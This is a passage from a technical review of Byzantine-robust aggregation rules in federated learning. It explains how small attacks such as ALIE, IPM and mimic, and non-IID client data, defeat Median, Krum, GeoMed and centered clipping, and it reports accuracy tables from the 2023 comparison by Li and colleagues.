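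They also measured the damage from a given shift by applying it to every client and averaging as usual. A shift of half a standard deviation (z = 0.5) reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to task difficulty. On MNIST, honest clients' gradients soon point in similar directions, so half a standard deviation is a small distance. The gradients vary more on CIFAR-10, so the same z allows a larger shift.

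Such small shifts do damage because they point the same way in every round. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and Median returns the honest average plus 0.25. The average of 15 honest values has a random error of about 0.26, so in a single round the shift is no larger than the noise. Over 100 rounds the shifts add up to 25, while the random errors partly cancel and add up to only about 2.6. Over 6,000 rounds, the length of Li and colleagues' FedSGD runs, the totals are about 1,500 and 20. The server multiplies both totals by the learning rate. As the loss rises, the gradient counteracts the shift and limits the drift, but training can still settle well away from the minimum.

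Rules that do not track individual clients cannot fully prevent this. To prove it, Karimireddy and colleagues compare two training problems:

- In one, every client is honest, but now and then a client draws a batch with a very large gradient. These rare gradients are a genuine part of the average.
- In the other, honest clients never produce such gradients, and Byzantine clients send them equally often.

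The server receives the same updates in both cases, but the two problems have different minima, so its solution must be wrong for at least one of them. For a strongly convex loss with curvature μ, the excess loss is at least of the order of (M/K)·σ²/μ, however long training lasts. The proof requires at least 4(1 + log T) Byzantine clients for T rounds, or about 39 for 6,000 rounds. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover a test with five attackers, though the mechanism is the same.

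### Large attacks, small attacks and unequal data

Noise and IPM with ε = 100 are large attacks that test whether a rule can reject or limit outliers. Most of the rules were designed to do this, but Mean fails because large updates dominate the average. IPM with ε = 0.5 and ALIE are small attacks that test whether a rule can distinguish a biased update from the normal variation among honest updates. SF and LF fall between the two groups because their updates can have an ordinary length but point in a harmful direction.

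Good results against large attacks are weak evidence that a rule resists small ones. At z = 0.25, the ALIE vector is about four times closer to the honest average than a typical honest update. A rule that selects the most central update will therefore tend to select the ALIE vector, and a rule that discards the most distant updates will discard honest ones first.

Non-IID data let small attacks deviate more without standing out from the honest updates. In FedSGD, the variance between honest updates in one coordinate is the sampling variance σ² plus the heterogeneity ζ². If σ² is 1 and ζ² is 0, ALIE with z = 0.25 shifts the attackers' value by 0.25. If ζ² is 9, the same z shifts it by about 0.79. Quadrupling the batch size would halve the shift on IID data, but with ζ² at 9 it would only reduce it from 0.79 to 0.76. Greater distances between honest updates also make Krum more likely to select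 an update from the small version of IPM.

When clients hold different data, a persistent deviation is also a less reliable sign of an attack. Sampling errors change from round to round, but an honest client with unusual data may deviate in much the same direction every round, as an ALIE attacker does. Karimireddy and colleagues exploit this with their mimic attack, where the Byzantine clients copy one honest client.

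For an ALIE attacker who is not omniscient, Baruch and colleagues propose estimating the honest average and standard deviations from the corrupted clients' data alone. This works if the data are IID and those clients are representative, but under a split like the one with alpha = 0.1, the five corrupted clients may have data quite unlike those of the other 15. Li and colleagues' attackers calculate both quantities from the honest updates, so their non-IID results apply to an attacker who can see those updates.

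None of these five attacks adapts to the server's aggregation rule, so Li and colleagues designed another one for ClippedClustering. The attacker clusters the honest updates into two groups and measures the average cosine similarity between the groups. It then chooses the direction farthest from the honest average that is still similar enough to the larger group to join it, and scales its update to the clipping threshold. The less similar the two honest groups are, the farther the attacker can turn its update from the honest average without being excluded.

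## Why robust rules can fail when every client is honest

A robust rule can miss the honest average in every round even without an attacker, because honest clients can also send updates that lie far from the others. *Learning from History* (Karimireddy et al.) shows this with small examples, a theorem and a test on MNIST, all using honest clients whose data are IID. When data differ across clients, the problem is harder to avoid because the same clients' updates lie far from the others round after round.

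### Where the middle differs from the average

Suppose 21 honest clients each send a single number, and 11 of them send +1 while ten send −1. The mean is 1/21, or about 0.05. Median returns +1, the eleventh number in sorted order, and so does GeoMed, which is the same as Median for single numbers. Krum must return a number that some client sent. With an assumed M of 5, it scores each client by the sum of squared distances to its 14 nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score. A client that sends +1 has ten exact copies among those neighbours and scores 16, while a client that sends −1 has nine and scores 20, so Krum also returns +1. Adding clients does not close the gap between these rules and the mean. If 1,001 of 2,001 clients send +1, the mean is 0.0005 and all three rules still return +1.

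The harm depends on whether the same clients send +1 every round. If each client draws its sign at random in each round, the rules return +1 about as often as −1, and the errors partly cancel. If each client's data determines its sign, the same 11 clients outvote the other 10 in every round.

IID data can also cause a persistent error if their distribution is lopsided. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density

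p(x) = 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1

Most values lie close to 1, but a long tail of larger values raises the mean to 1.5. The variance is only 0.75, and the median is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. As the number of clients grows, Mean therefore approaches 1.5 while Median approaches 1.26. If the server assumes that a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, TrimmedMean approaches about 1.29 and Krum about 1.21. Median, TrimmedMean and Krum all fall below the mean because they treat the rare large values as outliers, even though those values contribute a good part of the average.

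The theorem generalises this. There are simple convex problems, with gradients of bounded variance, on which ordinary training with Mean converges to the optimum but training with Median, GeoMed or Krum does not. This holds for any number of clients, even if all are honest. The older guarantees remain valid because they require more than bounded variance. For example, the density above has an infinite third moment, so it violates the skewness condition in Median's guarantee.

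*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that training with Median on non-IID data can stop at a point that doesn't minimize the average loss. In its example, three clients have the losses (w − 1)²/2, (w − 2)²/2 and (w − 10)²/2. The average loss is lowest at w = 13/3 ≈ 4.33. The gradients are w − 1, w − 2 and w − 10. Their median is always w − 2, so training stops at w = 2, where the average gradient is still about −2.33.

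If the third client's loss were (w − 1,000)²/2, training with Median would stop at the same point. This insensitivity protects the model from a Byzantine client, but here it excludes an honest one. More generally, the error bound that Chen and colleagues prove for Median does not shrink to zero with more rounds, and still allows a gradient about as large as the gap between the median and the mean of the clients' gradients.

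Karimireddy and colleagues trace such failures to the original purpose of median-based methods. Researchers in classical robust statistics wanted a high breakdown point and were not concerned with how close the output came to the average.

### A worked example with ten classes

Suppose 20 honest clients hold images of ten classes, with one class per client and two clients per class. Each class has its own feature, which equals 1 in images of that class and 0 in all others. The model has 100 weights, one from each feature to the score of each class, and it converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one. All the weights start at zero, so the model at first gives every class a probability of 0.1.

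Consider the weight from the cat feature to the cat score. On a cat image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for this weight is the predicted probability minus one, or −0.9. Suppose each client sends the negative of its gradient, as in FedAvg with one local step and a learning rate of 1. The two cat clients then send +0.9. The cat feature is always zero in the other 18 clients' images, so this weight does not affect their loss and they send 0.

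- Mean returns 1.8/20 = 0.09. It does the same for every other class, so the model learns all ten at the same rate.
- Median returns 0, because 18 of the 20 values are 0. The same is true of all 100 weights, so the model never changes and its accuracy stays at 10%. Li and colleagues measured the same accuracy for Median in their clean run on non-IID CIFAR-10.
- TrimmedMean with an assumed M of 5 discards both values of 0.9 along with three zeros at the top, and five more zeros at the bottom. It also returns 0. With an assumed M of 1, it keeps one of the two and returns 0.05. From an assumed M of 2 upwards, it returns 0.
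- CC with a radius larger than the distances between the updates returns Mean, 0.09.
- Clustering discards the smaller of its two groups, so at least one class has no influence on the result.

Krum returns one client's complete update. That update contains +0.9 for the weight from the client's feature to its own class and −0.1 for each of the nine weights from that feature to the other classes. Its squared length is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and the squared distance between updates from different classes is 1.80. With an assumed M of 5, each client's 13 nearest neighbours are its partner, at distance zero, and 12 clients from other classes. Every client therefore has the same score, 12 × 1.80 = 21.6, so Krum's first choice is arbitrary.

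Krum's first choice influences its later ones. Suppose it first picks a cat client. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the predicted probability of "cat" for cat images rises from 0.10 to 0.23. The cat clients' next updates are shorter, with a squared length of 0.66, which brings them closer to everyone else's. Their score falls to 18.7, while the other clients' score falls only to 21.1, so Krum picks a cat client again. The gap widens, and the model never learns the other nine classes. In their paper on heterogeneous datasets, Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that for training to converge, the rule must choose each honest client about equally often, not just pick an honest client each time.

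GeoMed equals Mean in this example by symmetry, because every class has the same number of clients. When one class has more clients than the others, GeoMed gives it more than its share of the weight. If eight of the 20 clients hold cats and the other 12 are spread as evenly as possible over the remaining classes, the cat update gets about 79% of the weight in GeoMed, compared with 40% in Mean, and every other class gets about a third of the weight it has in Mean. With nine cat clients, GeoMed returns the cat update exactly and ignores the other 11 clients. If a class has more than half the clients, GeoMed always returns that class's update, whatever the other clients send.

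The example exaggerates the problem because real images of different classes share edges, colours and shapes. A client with no cat images therefore still sends nonzero values for many of the weights that matter for cats. Median can then learn something, though it remains biased towards whatever most clients have in common.

### Why larger batches help only with IID data

Small batches cause the same failure on IID data. Suppose each of the 20 clients holds an equal mix of all ten classes but draws only one image per round. On average two clients draw a cat, so the server receives nearly the same updates as in the example, and Median returns 0. With a batch of 64, a typical client draws about six cats and sends 0.9 × 6/64, or about 0.08. All the clients send values near 0.09, and Median returns one of them.

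When each client holds a single class, updates differ because of heterogeneity (ζ²), which batch size does not affect. For example, a client that holds only cats sends +0.9 at any batch size.

Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that median or Krum may be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the sampling noise is close to a normal distribution. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced datasets and language tasks, where very large gradients are more common.

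On non-IID data, larger batches can even do harm, because sampling noise moves Median towards Mean. Chen and colleagues prove this for any fixed set of numbers. If each number receives independent, symmetric noise with a single peak and standard deviation b, the gap between the expected median and the mean is at most of the order of

(largest difference between the numbers)² / b

In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the expected value of Median from 0 to about 0.014. A standard deviation of 1 would raise it to about 0.08, close to the correct 0.09, but Median's value would then vary by about 0.3 from round to round. A wider spread of honest values also lets Byzantine clients shift the median further, so Chen and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy without attackers and robustness against them.

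The experiments used signSGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of Median. Each client held one or two of the ten MNIST digits. On a small subset of the images, with five clients and full gradients, training got stuck at a point where the average gradient was still large. With mini-batches or added noise, the gradient became small. On the full dataset with ten clients, signSGD without noise had very poor accuracy even on the training images.

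### Tests on MNIST with honest clients

In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues made each digit half as common as the one before in both the training and test images. They shuffled the training images and divided them among 16 honest clients, each of which sent the gradient of a single image per round. On average, eight clients drew the most common digit and four drew the next most common. Training with Median, GeoMed or Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of those two digits.

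CC and TrimmedMean did not have this limit, but TrimmedMean was probably equivalent to Mean here because its trim fraction was set to the Byzantine fraction, which was zero.

In their paper on heterogeneous datasets, Karimireddy and colleagues used batches of 32 images per client and added a non-IID split. The most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest, and from most to least common, each digit had about half as many images as the one before. They sorted the training images by digit and cut the list into equal parts, one per client. With 20 clients, about ten would hold only the most common digit and about five only the second most common. The last client would hold every image of the five rarest digits. The main text gives the number of clients as 20 and the appendix as 24, but the proportions are the same.

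The table shows test accuracy in percent after 4,500 rounds without Byzantine clients, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| GeoMed | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| CC | 98.78 | 98.78 |

Mean does almost equally well in both columns, so the non-IID split does not prevent the model from learning. The gaps between Mean and the other rules in the non-IID column, about 9 points for Krum, 18 for Median and 16 for GeoMed, come from the rules. Comparing rules within the non-IID column is safer than comparing the two columns, because the appendix lists both balanced and unbalanced digits for the test and the IID results may come from balanced data. Krum's result also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 5 points.

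A model that scores 80% or 90% in this test more likely never learned most of the digits than makes some mistakes on every digit. The test images have the same unequal class sizes as the training images, so a model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%, one that recognised three would score about 88%, and one that recognised four would score about 94%. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore interpret the results below 90% as coming from models that learned only the two or three most common digits.

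On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, such models would score 20% or 30%. On an unbalanced test set, a model that never recognised any of the five rarest digits could still score 97% overall. Only measuring accuracy separately for each digit would show that it missed them.

GeoMed's poor result fits the worked example. In that example, GeoMed equals Mean when the classes are the same size, but it follows a single class once that class has almost half the clients. Here the most common digit has about half the clients.

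CC performs about as well as Mean partly because it discards no client's update. The clipping radius also matters. Karimireddy and colleagues set it to 10, while the updates in the worked example are shorter than 1. If most of the MNIST gradients were also shorter than 10, CC clipped little and gave nearly the same result as Mean.

The theory for CC has a similar limitation. It guarantees the exact average when every client is honest, but the proof sets the radius to infinity in that case, which turns CC into Mean. A server that does not know whether attackers are present cannot choose the radius this way.

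### The mimic attack

Attackers can create a similar imbalance even when the classes are equally common. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, every Byzantine client copies the update of the same honest client. With M Byzantine clients, the server receives that update M + 1 times and gives too much weight to one client's data. The copies' length and direction do not reveal the attackers, because the original update is genuine. A server could search for exact duplicates, but attackers could add a little noise to each copy.

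The attackers can copy any honest client, but copying some does more damage than copying others. To choose a damaging one, they observe the honest updates for about one pass through the data and find the direction in which these updates vary most. They then copy a client whose updates lie far out in that direction. This requires access to all the honest clients' updates, whereas copying an arbitrary client requires access only to that client's updates.

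The test used 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, so M/K was 0.2. All ten MNIST digits were about equally common. For the non-IID version, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by digit and divided them among the 20 honest clients, which gives each digit about two clients, as in the worked example. If the attackers copy a cat client in that example, seven of the 25 clients send the cat update:

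- Mean returns 0.25 for the weight from the cat feature to the cat score and 0.07 for the corresponding weight of each other class. The model learns cats faster than the rest, but it still learns everything.
- GeoMed gives the cat update about 38% of the weight, compared with 28% in Mean.
- Median still returns 0 for every weight, since 18 of the 25 clients send 0 for the cat weights and 23 do for the others.
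- TrimmedMean with an assumed M of 5 returns 0.12 for the cat weight and 0 for the corresponding weights of the other nine classes.
- Krum, with the same assumed M, gives the cat clients and their imitators a score of 21.6 and all other clients 30.6. It picks the cat update from the first round on.

The measured accuracies, in percent, follow roughly the same order:

| Rule | IID, mimic attack | Non-IID, mimic attack |
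|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| GeoMed | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| CC | 93.16 | 91.53 |

On IID data the attack has little effect, because honest updates are similar and extra copies of one add little bias. On non-IID data, Krum loses 53 points and Median 27, while Mean loses less than one. No robust rule does better than Mean on either kind of data, even though a fifth of the clients are Byzantine. Mean does well here because the attack uses only vectors of ordinary length.

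It is unclear how much of the damage comes from the attackers, because Karimireddy and colleagues do not report a 600-round run without attackers on the same balanced non-IID split. In the worked example, Krum learns only one class even when every client is honest, and the attackers only determine which class it is. Krum may therefore have lost some of the 53 points even without an attack. The results for Krum and GeoMed also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 7 and 9 points over three runs.

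Karimireddy and colleagues ran a simulation without any training, to separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of learning. Each honest client sends a vector whose coordinates are +1 or −1 at random, and the Byzantine clients all copy the first client. GeoMed comes slightly closer to the true average than Median and Krum, but all three have larger errors than Mean at every Byzantine fraction they plotted.

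Mimic has since become a standard test. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it alongside ALIE, IPM and an attack that reverses the average honest update. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) modifies mimic so that the attackers copy an outlying honest client that still has many other honest updates around it, which makes the copies harder to detect. This version was often the most damaging of the five attacks the paper tested on Median, TrimmedMean, GeoMed and MultiKrum, even when the server first averaged the updates in small random groups, a step called bucketing.

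## The 2023 comparison: design and results on IID data

Papers that introduce a robust rule usually choose their own dataset, attacks and training settings to test it, so their accuracies cannot be ranked against one another. Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients, while Xie and colleagues used 25, of which 11 or 12 were Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues also used 25 for CIFAR-10, but divided the training images among the honest clients only, so no training data was lost to Byzantine clients.

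Li and colleagues, whose study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* in January 2023, compared Mean and the eight robust rules under the same conditions. Every run had 20 clients, all taking part in every round, and five of them were Byzantine except in the clean runs. The other settings depended only on the dataset and the training algorithm:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two-layer perceptron | Compact Convolutional Transformer |
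| Images per client, IID | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| FedSGD | 6,000 rounds | 6,000 rounds |
| FedAvg | 600 rounds of 50 local steps | 600 rounds of 50 local steps |

The transformer is a small image-recognition network, chosen because devices in federated learning often have little memory and computing power. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first third of the rounds, then 0.05, and 0.025 for the last sixth. Each dataset had an IID split and a Dirichlet split with alpha = 0.1. The study reports 504 accuracies, half of them on IID data, with one for each combination of two datasets, two algorithms, two splits, nine rules and seven conditions (a clean run and six attack settings).

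Using one learning rate for every rule keeps the runs comparable but may disadvantage rules with noisy output, such as Krum, which might do better with smaller steps. Each combination has only one reported accuracy and no standard deviation, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. FedSGD and FedAvg also used different amounts of computation. On CIFAR-10, a FedSGD client went through its data about 154 times and a FedAvg client 768 times.

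### Accuracy on IID CIFAR-10

The tables show test accuracy in percent, with the small attacks on the left and the large ones on the right. With FedSGD, the results were:

| Rule | Clean | IPM, ε = 0.5 | ALIE | SF | LF | IPM, ε = 100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.35 | 81.22 | 10.00 | 57.62 | 75.86 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Krum | 67.47 | 58.17 | 10.00 | 65.24 | 67.90 | 50.60 | 60.26 |
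| GeoMed | 63.25 | 59.40 | 26.21 | 65.29 | 66.52 | 36.79 | 22.55 |
| AutoGM | 66.16 | 42.70 | 10.00 | 65.16 | 66.55 | 66.69 | 48.06 |
| Median | 78.78 | 44.42 | 10.00 | 68.76 | 59.60 | 33.31 | 10.00 |
| TrimmedMean | 82.06 | 51.30 | 10.00 | 68.49 | 54.63 | 34.97 | 16.33 |
| CC | 82.21 | 81.20 | 38.81 | 15.76 | 23.08 | 8.76 | 10.00 |
| Clustering | 81.80 | 79.64 | 77.48 | 61.89 | 76.37 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
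| ClippedClustering | 81.58 | 80.34 | 10.00 | 77.94 | 79.18 | 81.32 | 73.89 |

With FedAvg, they were:

| Rule | Clean | IPM, ε = 0.5 | ALIE | SF | LF | IPM, ε = 100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.19 | 76.18 | 78.10 | 10.00 | 69.45 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Krum | 72.04 | 54.53 | 75.55 | 70.41 | 72.22 | 72.32 | 71.92 |
| GeoMed | 72.93 | 49.76 | 75.97 | 10.00 | 73.72 | 69.80 | 71.92 |
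| AutoGM | 73.13 | 44.64 | 75.39 | 71.40 | 72.88 | 69.11 | 71.13 |
| Median | 80.74 | 66.39 | 76.48 | 73.86 | 77.94 | 65.01 | 75.43 |
| TrimmedMean | 80.76 | 73.42 | 77.66 | 66.52 | 76.42 | 61.13 | 73.08 |
| CC | 80.01 | 77.77 | 78.53 | 10.00 | 69.80 | 10.00 | 24.71 |
| Clustering | 80.15 | 77.74 | 78.12 | 10.00 | 75.61 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| ClippedClustering | 79.71 | 78.80 | 77.73 | 78.01 | 63.07 | 78.44 | 78.82 |

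An accuracy of 10.00% is no better than guessing. On MNIST, many failed runs ended at 11.35% or 9.80%, the shares of the digits 1 and 0 in the test images, so the model in those runs probably gave the same answer for every image.

The attackers' vectors may not be the only cause of such collapses. *Blades* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a simulator for these experiments, examined failed runs on images of clothing under a noise attack. The honest clients' gradients had exploded, and the model could not recover. Gradient clipping and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, reduced the problem.

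### Accuracy lost without an attacker

In the clean FedSGD runs, Krum, AutoGM and GeoMed scored 15 to 19 points lower than Mean. Median scored less than four points lower, and the other rules less than one.

Krum does worse than Mean because it uses less data per step. Mean averages 20 gradients of 64 images each, so every step uses 1,280 images. Krum returns one client's gradient, computed on 64 images, so the sampling variance of its output is roughly 20 times as large. The gap is smaller with FedAvg (72.04% for Krum against 80.19% for Mean), where a single update already reflects 50 batches.

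GeoMed's loss of accuracy is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that all three distance-based rules tend to select a single update, which is true of Krum by definition. But if honest updates scatter in unrelated directions around their average, their pulls on that average nearly cancel, so the exact geometric median should lie close to it. In the clean IID MNIST test in Karimireddy and colleagues' paper on heterogeneous datasets, GeoMed was within 0.2 points of Mean. In the 2023 study's FedSGD runs on IID MNIST, however, GeoMed scored 95.97%, closer to Krum's 96.04% than to Mean's 97.13%. The server only approximates the geometric median, and the approximation may have stopped near one client's update, but this is a guess.

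### Large and small attacks

Krum, GeoMed and AutoGM resisted the large attacks as intended when used with FedAvg, staying within about four points of their clean accuracy under Noise and IPM with ε = 100. Li and colleagues write that these rules also handle both attacks well with FedSGD, but GeoMed's accuracy fell to 36.79% under Noise and 22.55% under IPM.

The small version of IPM (ε = 0.5) reduced accuracy more for AutoGM and Krum than for Mean. With FedSGD, AutoGM lost 23 points and Krum lost nine, while Mean lost only about one because the attack shortens its step but leaves it pointing in the right direction.

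Median and TrimmedMean lost many points under both versions of IPM, because even a bounded error can flip the sign of the aggregate. For normally distributed honest values with mean 1 and standard deviation 10, Median returns about −3.3 at ε = 100. TrimmedMean with an assumed M of 5 returns about −4.2, because it discards the five largest honest values along with the attackers' five.

Clustering scored 79.64% at ε = 0.5 and 10.00% at ε = 100, although the attackers' vectors point in the same direction at both values and the rule ignores length when grouping vectors. ε would not have mattered if the rule had excluded the attackers in every round, so most likely they were in the larger group in at least some rounds. At ε = 0.5 this only shortens the step, but at ε = 100 a few such rounds could ruin the model.

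ClippedClustering limits the damage from those rounds by shortening the attackers' vectors, and it scored 81.32% at ε = 100. It had the highest accuracy in eight of the 12 attack columns in the two tables. It also did well on IID MNIST, where its lowest score was 92.71%, under Noise with FedSGD. Li and colleagues designed this rule themselves, and three of them also worked on the Blades study, which used 60 clients and a different network for CIFAR-10. ClippedClustering also withstood most of the attacks in that study with FedAvg on IID data.

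The attack that Li and colleagues tailored to ClippedClustering was more successful. With FedSGD on IID data, accuracy fell little when at most 15% of the clients were Byzantine. When more than 25% were, the training loss fluctuated or rose. With FedAvg on IID MNIST, training converged at every fraction of Byzantine clients they tried.

### ALIE and the sampling variance

ALIE was the most effective attack on FedSGD with CIFAR-10. It reduced six of the nine rules, including Mean and ClippedClustering, to 10% accuracy. On IID MNIST, no rule fell below 95.9% under the same attack. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger variance of gradients on CIFAR-10, which allows a larger shift.

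Mean also moves further under a stronger attack, by only about 0.06 standard deviations at z = 0.25 but by 0.25 at z = 1. The study does not give its exact z, but the sample code for ALIE in the Blades paper adds one standard deviation. The 2023 runs may therefore also have used z = 1, which would help explain why even Mean collapsed.

When the spread is small, ALIE can improve a rule's accuracy. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, Krum rose from 72.04% in the clean run to 75.55% under ALIE, and GeoMed and AutoGM improved by two to three points. On IID MNIST, all three rules had the same accuracy under ALIE (95.96% with FedSGD and 97.86% with FedAvg), probably because they all returned the attackers' vector. That vector is the average of 15 honest updates plus a shift, so it is a better update than any single client's when the shift is small.

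To test the role of variance directly, Li and colleagues repeated the FedSGD runs on IID CIFAR-10 under ALIE with larger batches. The honest standard deviation, and with it the attackers' shift, should shrink with the square root of the batch size:

| Batch size | Standard deviation, relative to a batch of 64 |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.71 |
| 512 | 0.35 |
| 2,500 | 0.16 |

Mean, AutoGM, TrimmedMean, CC and ClippedClustering became more robust as the batch size grew, which supports the explanation. But at a batch size of 2,500, only ClippedClustering reached an acceptable accuracy. Reducing the shift to about a sixth was not enough for the others, probably because a constant shift adds up over thousands of rounds. A client must also process 39 times as many images per round at 2,500 as at 64, and Li and colleagues do not recommend large batches as a defence.

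Clustering's result under ALIE is hard to reconcile with this test. It scored 77.48% at a batch size of 64, yet Li and colleagues write that every rule except ClippedClustering failed at a batch size of 2,500. ClippedClustering scored 10.00% at 64, although clipping does not change an update's direction, so both rules would form the same groups from the same updates. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether Clustering's 77.48% reflects real resistance to ALIE or a lucky run.

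Client momentum reduces the variance with less computation. In the Blades paper, Li and colleagues found that it consistently improved the rules' accuracy under ALIE on CIFAR-10. Server momentum helped little. It smooths the update after aggregation, when it already includes the attackers' shift.

### The Byzantine fraction

For the five standard attacks, Li and colleagues varied the number of Byzantine clients only with FedAvg on IID CIFAR-10. For some combinations of rule and attack, one attacker among 20 clients was enough:

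- Under IPM with ε = 0.5, a single attacker reduced the accuracy of Krum, GeoMed and AutoGM by about 10%.
- Under Noise, SF and IPM with ε = 100, CC and Clustering were already vulnerable to a single attacker.
- Median, TrimmedMean and ClippedClustering tolerated most attacks, especially at low fractions, but ClippedClustering lost accuracy under LF as the fraction rose.

A single attacker at ε = 100 makes Mean return (1 − 0.05 × 101)·h = −4.05·h, so any rule that behaves like Mean fails. At ε = 0.5, Mean would return 0.925·h, which is nearly harmless.

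Krum can select the attackers' vector at ε = 0.5 even if only one attacker sends it. The vector is a multiple of an average over 19 clients, so it has little sampling noise and can lie closer to the honest updates than they lie to one another. If the honest updates all lie at distance r from h in unrelated directions, Krum picks the lone attacker once r exceeds about 1.4 times the length of h. With five attackers sending the same vector, r only has to slightly exceed the length of h.

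### Why CC did so badly

CC was one of the weakest rules in the 2023 study, although it did best in almost all the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, who invented it. With FedSGD on IID CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed above 40% in only one of the six attack settings. The Blades paper also reports that CC could not match the other rules, but omits the numbers.

CC's scores are often almost the same as Mean's. With FedAvg on IID MNIST, the two differ by at most 0.03 points in the clean run and in five of the six attack settings, including two in which both rules failed. A clipping radius τ too large to affect most updates would explain much of this similarity.

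A simple case shows how large is too large. Suppose the centre is at zero, all 15 honest clients send h, and five attackers send −100·h. The honest clients move the result forward by 0.75·‖h‖, provided h is shorter than τ. After clipping, the attackers pull it back by (5/20)·τ. The result points the right way only if

τ < 3·‖h‖

More clipping steps do not change this threshold, because they bring the result to a point τ/3 behind h. Karimireddy and colleagues used τ = 100 by default. At that radius, CC would withstand the attack only if h were longer than 33. If h were shorter than 1, CC would not clip the attackers' vectors. With τ = 5, h would still have to be longer than about 1.7.

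Li and colleagues do not report the radius they used. In Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.centeredclipping*, the rule takes five steps per round and the default radius is 5, although the comment beside it gives 10. The documentation page, Blades' *fedlib.aggregators.Centeredclipping*, contains the same contradiction. This is a later version of the code, so the 2023 runs may have used a different radius, and the explanation remains an inference.

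CC with FedSGD's score on IID MNIST under IPM with ε = 100 supports it. The model scored 0.79%, far below the 10% or so it would get by giving the same answer for every image, so it must have learned to avoid the right answers. This could happen if clipping limited the size of each step but left it pointing the wrong way. Training would then increase the loss until h was about τ/3 long, when the honest clients' pull would balance the attackers'.

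Other scores are harder to explain if CC clipped nothing, because it would then have differed from Mean only by chance. With FedSGD on IID CIFAR-10, CC scored 15.76% under SF and 23.08% under LF, while Mean scored 57.62% and 75.86%. Under ALIE, CC scored higher, at 38.81% to Mean's 10.00%. Either CC did clip some updates in these runs, or training was so unstable that chance alone produced gaps of up to 53 points.

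The two studies disagree partly because of the attacks they chose. In their main comparison, Karimireddy and colleagues tested ALIE, label flipping, bit flipping (which reverses an update's sign) and IPM with ε = 0.1. None of these attacks uses unusually long vectors. Under this IPM attack, with 11 attackers among 25 clients, Mean would have returned about 0.52·h, a shorter step in the right direction. They ran Mean only without attackers, so their comparison does not show whether CC did well because it clipped or because it stayed close to Mean. Accuracy hardly changed for radii up to 1,000, which suggests the second explanation, since CC at that radius seldom clips an update of ordinary length. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as CC and Mean were the two best rules under the small version of IPM with FedSGD on CIFAR-10.

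In a separate test by Karimireddy and colleagues, CC with a radius of 100 withstood four of ten clients sending random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. Clipped random vectors largely cancel over many rounds if their mean is zero. IPM's vectors oppose the honest average in every round, and the noise in the 2023 study had a nonzero mean, so neither attack cancels this way.

The results for label flipping on CIFAR-10 still conflict. CC did well against it in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests but scored 23.08% with FedSGD in the 2023 study. The 2023 study used a different network and batch size, and possibly a different radius.

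## The 2023 comparison: results on non-IID data

Li and colleagues repeated every run on a Dirichlet split with alpha = 0.1, using the same models, learning rates and attacks as on IID data. With FedSGD, four of the eight robust rules did far worse than Mean even when all 20 clients were honest.

### Clean runs

The table compares test accuracy in percent without attackers.

| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
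|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 97.13 | 96.70 | 82.35 | 81.15 |
| Krum | 96.04 | 78.57 | 67.47 | 10.00 |
| GeoMed | 95.97 | 57.59 | 63.25 | 17.09 |
| AutoGM | 95.97 | 58.51 | 66.16 | 10.00 |
| Median | 96.07 | 80.10 | 78.78 | 10.00 |
| TrimmedMean | 97.13 | 96.70 | 82.06 | 80.98 |
| CC | 97.13 | 96.69 | 82.21 | 53.44 |
| Clustering | 97.11 | 96.79 | 81.80 | 79.37 |
| ClippedClustering | 97.04 | 95.91 | 81.58 | 76.83 |

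Mean's accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, so the non-IID split alone made the task only slightly harder. Krum, GeoMed, AutoGM and Median lost between 16 and 38 points on MNIST, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to or near the 10% expected from guessing. All four base their result on where updates concentrate, and Karimireddy and colleagues had already shown that such rules can fail to converge on heterogeneous data even without an attacker.

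The ranking on IID data did not predict the ranking on non-IID data well. On IID CIFAR-10, Median was within four points of Mean and well ahead of Krum, but it fell the most on non-IID data, by 69 points.

On MNIST, the models trained with the four rules learned to recognise some digits, but probably not all ten. The test set has about the same number of images of each digit, so GeoMed's 57.59% is roughly what a model would score if it recognised six digits and missed the other four. Accuracy for each digit would settle this, but the study does not report it. Under this split, a typical client has only about three digits for which it holds more than a fifth of the images it would get if they were divided evenly. Krum's 78.57% therefore suggests that it switched between clients during training, or kept selecting one with an unusually broad mix of digits.

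The other four robust rules average over many clients after trimming, clipping or grouping. They stayed within five points of Mean, except for CC on CIFAR-10.

### Runs with five attackers

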